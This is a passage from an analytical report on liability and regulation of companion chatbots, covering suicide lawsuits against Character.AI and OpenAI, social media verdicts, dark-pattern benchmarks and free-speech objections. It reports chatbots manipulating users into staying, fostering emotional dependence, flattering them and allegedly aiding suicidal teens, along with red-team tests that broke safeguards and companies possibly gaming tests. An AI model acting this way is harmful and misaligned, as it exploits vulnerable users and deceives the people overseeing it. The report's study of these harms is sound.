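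In 2019 the British government proposed a broad duty of care towards users. Fraser and colleagues argue that pressure for clarity narrowed this duty to a set of fairly specific rules, and that companies which follow them are protected from liability. They consider this inadequate for companion chatbots. Companies subject to the rules may disagree, since the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

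The Online Safety Act covers search services and services where users share content with one another. It can apply to an app that lets users publish chatbot characters, but it generally doesn't apply to a private chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content. In February 2026, the government promised to close this gap for illegal content. That change wouldn't affect chatbot messages urging users to stay, because they aren't illegal.

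### What an injured person must prove

Courts can hold companies responsible for dangerous designs without a new statute. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how plaintiffs are applying familiar doctrines, such as negligence and strict product liability, to conversations with language models. The details vary by state, but most chatbot suits rely on three kinds of claim.

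In California, a plaintiff can prove that a product's design is defective by showing that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can instead show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. For a chatbot, that might be the same model trained without a reward for getting thumbs-up clicks from users.

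In a **negligence** claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable company would, and that this failure caused her injury. The company's internal messages are very important evidence. OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update would also be useful evidence for someone injured by that version.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company knew, or could have known, about a danger that ordinary users wouldn't recognise, and that a warning would have made a difference. A notice that the chatbot is software would rarely make a difference, but a warning that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards would give users new information.

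Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have traditionally treated software as a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that once a court classifies a chatbot as a product, a well-developed and, in some people's view, highly punitive body of law applies. The distinction between products and services comes from physical goods, and it fits chatbots badly because the same app has fixed features that every user receives, like a car's brakes, and gives individual advice, like an accountant.

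### Why causation is hard after a suicide

Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is difficult because suicide usually has several causes, and the person who could best explain it has died. Courts also traditionally regarded suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation. They have made exceptions, for example when a defendant's conduct caused an uncontrollable impulse or when the defendant had a special responsibility for the person, as a hospital does for its patients.

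About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 2,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect. Someone's use of ChatGPT before their death is therefore very weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed to the death, and what the chatbot said to them is much better evidence.

Statistics could also lead a court to reject claims that are true. If a design raised the risk of suicide to $R$ times its normal level, the chance that it caused any particular death among its users would be $(R-1)/R$. If $R$ were 1.5, the design would have caused 50 of every 150 deaths, but each family could show only a one-in-three chance that it caused their relative's death. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so all 150 families would lose if they had no other evidence.

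Families usually have other evidence, because the chatbot's records contain the conversations. Lawyers can look for a change in the person's mood after a particular exchange, or for a moment when the chatbot discouraged him from telling his mother. They don't have to show that the chatbot was the only cause. In California, it must have been a substantial factor. Earlier depression doesn't excuse the company either, and any sign of it in the chatbot's records may show that the company had reason to be more careful.

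One federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar case in state court, but Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his explanation that whether the chatbot caused Adams' death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's.

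People who never used the chatbot have an even harder case to make. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If companies had such a duty, they would need to monitor conversations more closely and report more users to the police, including many who were only angry.

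### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders, and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of intense, partly romantic conversations with one of the app's characters. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service and not a product.

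In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had alleged, for example, that the app didn't verify users' ages or give them an adequate way to exclude indecent content. The judge also found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care, because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk.

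The distinction between design and ideas works well for age checks but badly for a chatbot's plea for the user to stay. A plea written by an engineer resembles a feature such as autoplay, but one the model composed while playing a lonely character is also a line of fiction. A lawyer could argue that training the model to prolong conversations was a design choice and that the plea resulted from it. The courts' response to this argument matters a great deal because chatbots do almost everything through words.

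Tech Justice Law, an organisation that helped bring the case, considers it especially notable that the court decided it had jurisdiction over the founders because of their personal involvement. The court also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant assistance and knew about the harms. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, sees the ruling as another sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product.

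The ruling was preliminary, though. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court didn't decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. A federal trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without publishing the terms. The families avoided a long trial and the risk of losing, but no jury examined how Character.AI had designed its characters.

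### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, for whom California named Adam's Law, was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed his suicidal thoughts with it. In August his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco. They claimed defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, and a violation of California's unfair competition law. They also brought a wrongful death claim for their own loss and a survival claim, which lets an estate sue over harm the person suffered before death.

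According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were, but that the company put continued engagement and session length ahead of Adam's safety. Proving this requires more than showing that ChatGPT continued the conversations. Its developers might have designed it to continue because they wanted longer sessions, or because they believed that ending a conversation with a suicidal boy would be dangerous.

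OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said that he had told ChatGPT about risk factors dating from several years before he first used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent.

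The 100 referrals help OpenAI but don't settle the case, because they also show that its software repeatedly detected the danger. If the same conversations contained encouragement or practical help, as the family alleges, a jury could conclude that OpenAI relied on a precaution that plainly wasn't working. The long history of suicidal thoughts is a better defence on causation, although the family needs to prove only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor.

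A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes the Raine case. One judge now manages the early stages of all twelve cases, which prevents contradictory rulings on shared questions. Each family must still prove what happened to its own relative.

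The San Francisco Focal reports in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the group had grown to 33 cases by December. One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father alleges that ChatGPT adopted the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. The family told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three chat sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A conversation about Greek ethics would also use these words often, though the count is odd. The allegation that ChatGPT helped him prepare posts to appear after his death is much more serious.

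Some plaintiffs are survivors, including those in two suits over mental health harms that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced alongside the Habib case. They can testify about how the chatbot affected them, and their doctors can examine them, so their cases may give courts more evidence about causation than the death cases that attract most attention.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims but can still argue negligence.

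### The verdicts against social media companies

Cases about social media have moved faster. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes thousands of claims by families, school districts and others, with the first state trial due to begin in Los Angeles in late January 2026 under Judge Carolyn Kuhl. The plaintiff, a young woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood, said they had made her compulsive and depressed. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

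In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found against Meta in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law. The Los Angeles award is trivial for companies of this size, but a thousand similar awards would total $6 billion.

This verdict matters for chatbots because it didn't depend on calling an app a product. Judge Kuhl had rejected the strict liability claims in 2023 but allowed the negligence claims to continue. Chatbot plaintiffs could therefore win on negligence even if OpenAI persuades the court that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. Chatbot companies may also lack one of social media's main defences, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, because a chatbot like ChatGPT writes its own replies.

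The comparison has limits. The jury could consider features such as endless scrolling and notifications separately from the videos people watched. A chatbot's most persuasive feature is usually what it says, so its design is harder to separate from its content. The plaintiff in Los Angeles was alive and could describe years of use, while many of the chatbot cases concern a few months of use that ended in a death. The Los Angeles verdict came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind the judges in those cases.

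### Uncertainty, and the temptation to hang up

A general duty lets courts respond to new tactics without waiting for a legislature, but the uncertainty burdens even companies that have done nothing wrong. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) points out that a defendant that eventually wins may still face bad publicity, pressure to settle and expensive demands for documents about its design decisions and tests. A large company can afford this, but a companion app company with ten employees might close or never add a feature that would have helped people.

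Enforcing a duty through a lawsuit also takes money and time and causes stress for the injured person, as Fraser and colleagues note. A family that has lost a child may not want to spend three years in a lawsuit and go through the child's messages in court.

More worryingly, companies may respond by refusing to talk with distressed people. Fraser and colleagues use OpenAI's figures to estimate that ChatGPT has more than a million conversations a week involving suicidal thoughts. If talking carefully with all these people prevented 100 deaths a year but contributed to ten others, the ten families could sue, but nobody could identify the 100 people who lived. Under the People-First bill, the company could have to pay for all ten deaths even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Its cheapest response would be to show a helpline number and end the conversation.

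Such a refusal could be harmful. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on research at Data & Society, a New York research institute, in which people described using general-purpose chatbots when alone and vulnerable to talk about shame, grief and other things they felt unable to share elsewhere. Someone who has finally admitted that she wants to die may take an abrupt refusal as another rejection.

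The California Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors at the church had counselled a young man who later died by suicide, and his parents sued them for failing to refer him to a psychiatrist. The court held that the pastors had no such duty, partly because imposing one might discourage people from offering or seeking help. OpenAI can use the same argument, but the pastors didn't charge for their advice and hadn't designed a product for hundreds of millions of people.

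The Raine case shows how hard it is to give companies the right incentive. In an amended complaint, the family criticised OpenAI for changing its guidelines in 2024 so that ChatGPT would stay in conversations about suicide instead of refusing them. Yet many clinicians would prefer a chatbot to continue the conversation while encouraging the person to get help. If a court treated staying in the conversation as a defect in itself, every company would have a reason to make its chatbot end such conversations. It would be better for courts to examine how the chatbot behaved during the conversation.

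Chatbots can do more than either refuse or carry on as before. OpenAI has introduced systems that move users in severe distress to a less emotional model, and parental controls that can alert a parent. Fraser and colleagues find this promising, although OpenAI admits that distress is hard to detect reliably. Oduro recommends that laws require chatbots to make such conversations less intense, using methods that clinicians have informed and tested, and to make clear transitions to human support. For example, a chatbot could keep talking with the user until someone answers the helpline.

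Legislators could encourage this by treating a well-tested crisis protocol as strong evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. A company that followed its protocol but ignored signs that the protocol was failing would still be liable. Liability should also depend on a defect or a lack of care, so that a company benefits from making its chatbot safer and not only from serving fewer people.

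A duty of loyalty would help here too. A company that ends a conversation with a frightened teenager solely to reduce its own legal risk is putting its interests ahead of hers. She might find it hard to prove that motive, but the company's instructions to the model and the emails about why it adopted them could show it.

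## How a regulator could test a chatbot

One transcript shows little about how often a chatbot pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, because its conversations are private and the wording of its replies varies. A hidden cancel button on a website is easier to check, since an inspector can open the page, take a screenshot and look again the next week.

The product can also change between inspections. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models but kept the July versions in Codex and Work, two of its other products. A tester who recorded only the model's name would not have known which version she had tested.

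Some failures appear only in long conversations. Goutbeek describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. The group got a detailed suicide plan and note after 65 minutes. Emotional dependence takes far longer to develop, and inspectors can't spend six months chatting with a product before they report on it.

### Scripted prompts and DarkBench

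The cheapest method is to send a chatbot prepared messages and grade the replies. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built an early benchmark, or standard test, of this kind. It covers six categories of dark pattern:

- **Brand bias:** favouring the company's own products.
- **User retention:** fostering a sense of friendship with the user.
- **Sycophancy:** bending the truth to reinforce the user's beliefs.
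- **Anthropomorphism:** suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings.
- **Harmful generation:** producing dangerous or harmful content.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it.

The researchers wrote example prompts for each category, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results. They sent the final 660 prompts to 14 models, which produced 9,240 replies. Three of those models graded every reply. On average, the graders found the dark pattern in 48% of replies. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. User retention appeared in 77% of replies to the prompts designed to elicit it, and sycophancy in 13%.

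The 77% figure is less damning than it looks. One prompt comes from someone who has had an awful day, has nobody to talk to and asks the chatbot to be a friend, so a kind reply could easily count as fostering friendship. The prompts also wouldn't show how the invented companion responds to "I have to go", because they ask for company instead of ending a conversation.

All 14 models that Kran and colleagues tested are now old, and the study couldn't cover the private instructions that companies add to their finished products. Such instructions can greatly change how a model behaves. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes HumaneBench, a test of 15 models using 800 prompts. Only four models kept their safeguards when testers told them to disregard users' well-being. A regulator therefore needs to test the app people use as well as the model behind it.

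Single questions can also miss behaviour that appears under pressure. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found two to three times as much sycophancy in 13 assistants during arguments as when they were asked directly for their opinions.

### How many goodbyes to collect

To test the invented companion, an inspector could start 400 conversations, chat for a few minutes in each and then say goodbye. Suppose 20 of the 400 replies, or 5%, are manipulative. The margin of error is

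$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021,$$

so the 95% range for the true rate is about 2.9% to 7.1%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 conversations.

This estimate is precise enough to show that the pleas aren't isolated incidents, but not to tell whether a modest improvement is real. If the company updated the model and the inspector then found 12 pleas in another 400 goodbyes, the measured rate would have fallen from 5% to 3%. The 95% range for that change runs from a fall of 4.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.7, so the update may have had no effect.

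The formula applies only if the replies are independent, so 400 replies from ten long conversations would give the inspector much less information than 400 independent ones. The grading must also be accurate. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and the grader catches 80% of manipulative replies but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a typical sample of 400, the grader would flag 16 manipulative replies and 19 harmless ones, for a measured rate of almost 9%. Collecting more replies wouldn't correct that error.

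### Simulated users

Longer tests use a second language model to play the user. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to play four characters, including a recent widower and a student worried about an exam. Each began with an ordinary request. In some conversations the character then became steadily more attached to the chatbot, treated it as a person, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. In a control version the character did none of these.

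The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. An AI grader scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging attachment. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok. Large and small models from the same company scored similarly, which suggests a company's training choices matter more than the size of its model. If so, a company ordered to reduce this behaviour could probably do it.

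Twelve exchanges are far fewer than a person might have with a chatbot over a year of evenings. In one trial run of 36 exchanges, Grok called the user "my beloved" and pledged its "unwavering devotion". Some of the scripts had the user come back "the next day", but a simulated user can't become lonely or stop seeing friends, so the method shows how the chatbot behaves but not how that affects people. Singh and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a user's growing attachment, not whether they start it, so testing whether a companion pleads unprompted would require a different method.

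*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 809 criteria in 48,540 conversations of up to six exchanges with simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for helpful behaviour but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour.

| Model | Harmful behaviour avoided, all tests | Psychological tests only |
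| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 55.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.9% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.5% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8% | 23.6% |

On the 12 harmful behaviours in the emotional dependence set, the average score was 35.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 59.7%. Models avoided inviting the user to continue or return in 1.7% of conversations, but this criterion is broad and might also count offers of help, such as "Would you like me to draft that email?", as failures. The researchers told the simulated user to provoke failures, so none of these percentages estimates how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

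Grok did badly on CoMPASS and quite well on ImpactBench. The newer model may behave better, or the two tests may measure different things. Either way, a regulator shouldn't rely on an old ranking.

### When the graders disagree

CoMPASS used two AI graders, which ranked the eight models almost identically. But in 10 of 24 comparisons, the graders disagreed about whether a particular kind of pressure had made a model significantly worse, and in seven comparisons they disagreed about the direction of the effect. One grader gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while the other gave that score to only 9%. If a regulator fined a company based on the first grader's scores, the company could use the second's to contest the fine.

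Human graders don't fully solve the problem. In ImpactBench, the majority view of the outside experts matched the AI grader in 83% of the cases they reviewed. But on four criteria that several experts assessed, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. Kran and colleagues measured agreement between people and AI graders on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.27 for one grader on sycophancy to 0.98 for another on harmful content.

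Narrow questions should help raters agree. Two people may disagree about whether a reply "fosters unhealthy attachment", but they can quickly agree on whether a chatbot said it was lonely after the user said goodbye. The two researchers who classified companion apps' farewells for De Freitas and colleagues agreed almost every time. Easier agreement is another advantage of laws that list specific behaviours, as Washington's does.

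### What OpenAI reports about emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Gizmodo put the figures at 1.2 million people and 0.03% of messages. If the rate hasn't changed, about 1.8 million of today's 1.2 billion weekly users show these signs.

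Some of those users may just be fond of ChatGPT, and other users may be dependent without writing anything the company's software detects, so the figure isn't a count of dependent people. It is also a weekly figure, so the number affected at some point in a year could be much higher.

OpenAI also tests its models for emotional reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that OpenAI says cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), users got the update on 3 October, more than three weeks before OpenAI published these results. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its voice products' emotional reliance score had risen from 0.72 to 0.91, where higher is better. It cautioned that the test used deliberately difficult, artificial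 prompts and didn't indicate performance across all real conversations.

These disclosures are more informative than the counts of crisis referrals that California will require. But OpenAI chose the tests, the graders and what to publish. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would require companies to test for dependence risks to minors, but the same problem would remain unless someone independent checked the results.

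### Real conversations and rare harms

Logs of real conversations can show what simulations can't, such as how a user's messages change over a year or whether pleas became more common after an update. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) coded participants' chats with their companions. One participant, while sharing personal problems, felt sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else", but the log alone can't show whether the participant really had no one else.

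A random sample of logs can easily miss a rare harm. If a harm affects 0.15% of users, a sample of 1,000 users will contain one or two affected people on average, but the chance that it contains none is

$$(1-0.0015)^{1000} \approx 0.22.$$

So a regulator would have about a 22% chance of finding no affected users, even if the harm affected 1.8 million people. It would need to test about 2,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user, and about 67,000 to find 100. MIT Media Lab warns that platform-wide averages can also hide affected people.

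It would be more efficient to oversample heavy users, or people who often write about loneliness, and correct for this when estimating the overall rate. But finding them requires analysing everyone's use first, and the signs may be hard to detect. OpenAI says that signs of self-harm or violence risk can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

### Records of training and experiments

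A regulator with legal powers could ask a company for records of what it trained its model to do. These would include the instructions to human raters, the signals that training rewarded, and the measures that managers watched when deciding whether to release an update. In the GPT-4o episode, a regulator would have learned more from a few such documents than from thousands of transcripts, because the documents would have shown that training rewarded thumbs-up clicks and that the company had no test for sycophancy.

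Product experiments may be even better evidence. If a company tried two goodbye messages and kept the one that made sessions longer, its data would show both the effect on real users and that staff knew about it. Other internal records, such as stated goals, are weaker evidence of how the product behaves, because a company can sincerely aim for "user satisfaction" and still end up with a chatbot that sends messages begging users to stay.

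Oduro recommends that laws require companies to document model changes and keep an audit trail of the risks their systems detect and how they respond. With these records, an inspector could match a complaint from March to the model that was running then, even if the company has since changed it.

### Trials with consenting users

Only an experiment on people can show that a design causes harm. A short trial could follow *AI Watchdog* (2026), which planted five dark patterns at set points in each of two otherwise natural chatbot conversations and recorded whether participants did what the chatbot suggested, such as choosing a particular hotel.

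Long trials are harder to justify ethically, because nobody should deliberately give a lonely person a manipulative companion for a year. A regulator could instead ask existing users to volunteer and remove the pleas for a randomly chosen half. But if a harm affects only 0.15% of users, a trial with 1,000 people would probably include only one or two who suffered it. Volunteers may also differ from the most attached users.

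European law is also an obstacle. Goutbeek points out that studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would require classifying it as a medical device and having it registered and approved, though the same patients can use it at home without any of this. He wants the law to allow research on any use that is legal.

### Gaming the test

A chatbot company could make its product behave better during a test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. The company could do this by recognising an inspector's account or by training its model on the published test questions. Kran and colleagues themselves suggest training models on DarkBench to remove dark patterns. Done well, this would improve the product, but a badly trained model would avoid dark patterns on the benchmark's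 660 prompts and still use them in other conversations.

Regulators can make cheating harder by keeping some scenarios secret, replacing them often and testing through ordinary accounts on ordinary phones. They also need to check which settings a company uses in its own tests, because it could test its most careful setting and sell a cheaper one. OpenAI sensibly runs its safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning available in its products, because most use happens there.

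A company can obstruct outside testers by changing its terms of service or blocking their accounts. Goutbeek would bar companies from obstructing independent safety tests of chatbots that people use for emotional support.

### Independent ratings and private conversations

Goutbeek's larger proposal is an independent body modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. He cites research that found a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but when the Rover 100 got one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it.

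Chatbot ratings might have less effect than car crash-test ratings because users may like the behavior that lowers a chatbot's score. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the adviser that flattered them. A rating could also be out of date within weeks. Parents and schools would probably heed ratings more than adults choosing a companion for themselves, so ratings would still have some value.

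Ratings can rely on simulated users, but research on dependence needs real conversations, which raise the strongest privacy objection. People whom Data & Society interviewed used chatbots as what Oduro calls "private emotional rooms". Deleting names from a log does little to protect a woman who has written about her divorce, her village and her sister's illness, because anyone who knows her could recognise her. If she learned that researchers might read her messages, she might stop confiding in the chatbot. Oduro still wants a clear process for independent researchers to assess how chatbots behave.

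Companies already analyse these conversations, as OpenAI must have done to produce its 0.15%, but every additional reader adds a privacy risk. It would be safer for researchers to submit their code to the company, which would run it on its own computers and return only totals. An auditor would check that the company ran the right code on the right data. The researchers would never see a message, but they also couldn't notice anything they hadn't thought to count. Users could instead donate their logs, which would give researchers the full text, but only from people willing to share it.

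How much access a regulator needs to users' private data depends on the rule it enforces. It can use 400 test conversations to check whether a chatbot breaks a ban on pleading with users who say goodbye, without reading any real user's messages. To enforce a rule against designs that make people dependent, it will probably need some private data from real users.

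## Objections from free speech, adult choice and conflicting laws

A ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay is easy to test but hard to defend in an American court, because it stops a product from using certain words. Critics also say that such rules treat adults like children, make everyone prove their age, and force small companies to follow a different law in each state. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a law written specifically for chatbots is constitutional. The closest case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which Elon Musk's xAI challenged in July as a violation of free speech. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the judge ruled against xAI in September because it had waited almost three months to sue. Legal arguments about companion chatbots therefore have to rely mostly on social media cases.

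### Whose speech is it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, so a company that challenges a chatbot law on First Amendment grounds must first show that the law restricts somebody's speech. Although a chatbot isn't a person and has no rights of its own, the company may be speaking through it, and users have a right to receive information and ideas.

In the Garcia case in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Character.AI's maker rely on its users' free speech rights but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects, but had not explained why words generated by a language model express anything. She also cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company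 leaves a decision to AI.

The judge left open whether the output is protected, so Tech Justice Law goes too far in taking her ruling to mean that it is unprotected because no human intended to express it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong, and the free-speech group FIRE urged a higher court to review the ruling immediately. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeal court had done so. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts the case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely called him an embezzler. He lost partly because he couldn't show the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires when a public figure sues a publisher.

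Courts will probably end up protecting most chatbot output, if only because people have a right to read it. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, even though the foreign governments that sent it might have had no rights in the United States. If chatbot output had no protection, a state could ban output that criticised its governor.

### Regulating words and regulating design

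Free speech protection for a chatbot's words does not cover every choice a company makes in designing the product. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that a company expresses itself when it removes or demotes posts under its own standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what each user has clicked on.

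California's SB 976 restricts feeds that choose posts for minors based on their personal data, unless a parent consents. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block this rule outright. Some feeds express a company's own message and others reflect users' preferences, so each company would have to show how its own feed worked. But the court found that a rule against showing minors a post's "like" count was probably unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports.

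Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) let California enforce the feed rule for now. The companies had argued that their feeds conveyed the message "we think you'll find this interesting". Judge Edward Davila replied that nobody at the companies decides what is interesting. Software predicts it from past behaviour, he reasoned, so the feed reflects the user. He didn't think that setting engagement as the goal was expressive either. He contrasted it with a ban on nudity, which people wrote and which reflects a moral judgement.

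This reasoning would help a state regulate engagement optimisation. If the decision to maximise engagement isn't expression, a law against rewarding session length in training might not restrict speech. The reasoning helps much less with a ban on particular replies. A feed ranks posts that other people wrote, and a teenager can still search for any of them, whereas a ban on pleas removes sentences the chatbot would otherwise have written. Chatbot companies also write rules for how their models should behave, and these look more like the nudity rule than like a prediction of clicks.

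A law that defines the forbidden design only by its effects is also legally risky. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas ban on social media features that companies know can cause harm, because it prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). A broad ban on "addictive" chatbots could fail for the same reason.

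*Moody* also made it harder to strike down a whole law at once, because the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In June 2026, according to Masnick, a Florida judge called that state's law "literally impossible" to obey but still sent the case to trial. States may therefore be able to enforce flawed chatbot laws for years before a court rules on them.

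### How strictly a court reviews the rule

Once a court knows what a rule restricts, it chooses a test. The choice often decides the case.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on what the speech says | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important interest, and not much more burden than necessary |
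| Commercial speech test | The rule restricts truthful advertising or sales talk | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Compelled disclosure test | The rule requires factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |
| Rational basis | The rule doesn't restrict speech | A reasonable purpose |

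**A reminder that the chatbot is AI** should survive a free speech challenge, because it states a fact that hardly anyone disputes and showing it every three hours is a light burden. A law that interrupted a role-play every five minutes might not survive. Health warnings are more vulnerable because companies dispute the science behind them. A federal judge blocked Colorado's social media warnings for minors in November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice (2026) compares Minnesota's warning labels to making schoolchildren salute the flag, which the Supreme Court forbade in 1943. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a similar suit on 13 November. California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This disclosure is easier to challenge than the AI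 reminder because it reads more like a warning than a fact.

**A ban on guilt-inducing replies** is more likely to be struck down. An inspector has to read a reply to know whether it breaks the rule, which suggests that the rule is content-based and must survive strict scrutiny. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but the state also needs evidence that its rule addresses a real harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state hadn't shown that the games caused harm. The experiments on goodbyes used adults and found an effect of about 80 seconds. Washington's law is more likely to survive than a ban covering all users, because it protects only minors and requires only reasonable measures. But it still names emotions such as loneliness and guilt, and a company would argue that both are common in fiction.

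Lawmakers could reduce the risk by regulating what a companion does, regardless of what it says. For example, a companion could have to end the conversation whenever the user presses a button or says goodbye, whether it was about to plead, tell a joke or give a recipe. A court would be more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to such a rule. The rule would need an exception for users in danger, which would depend on content, but only to permit more speech. States can also act against false sales talk, which has no constitutional protection. That would cover a companion that says "You'll lose me unless you upgrade" when the free version will continue, but not one that says "Please stay a little longer", which doesn't offer to sell anything.

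**A neutrality rule** would almost certainly fail in court if it applied to every chatbot. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court rejected Texas's attempt to correct what the state saw as an imbalance in political posts, and dictating a chatbot's answers would be more intrusive. President Trump's order on ideological neutrality is easier to defend because it concerns what the government buys. Even so, the government can't use a contract to control what a company says outside it.

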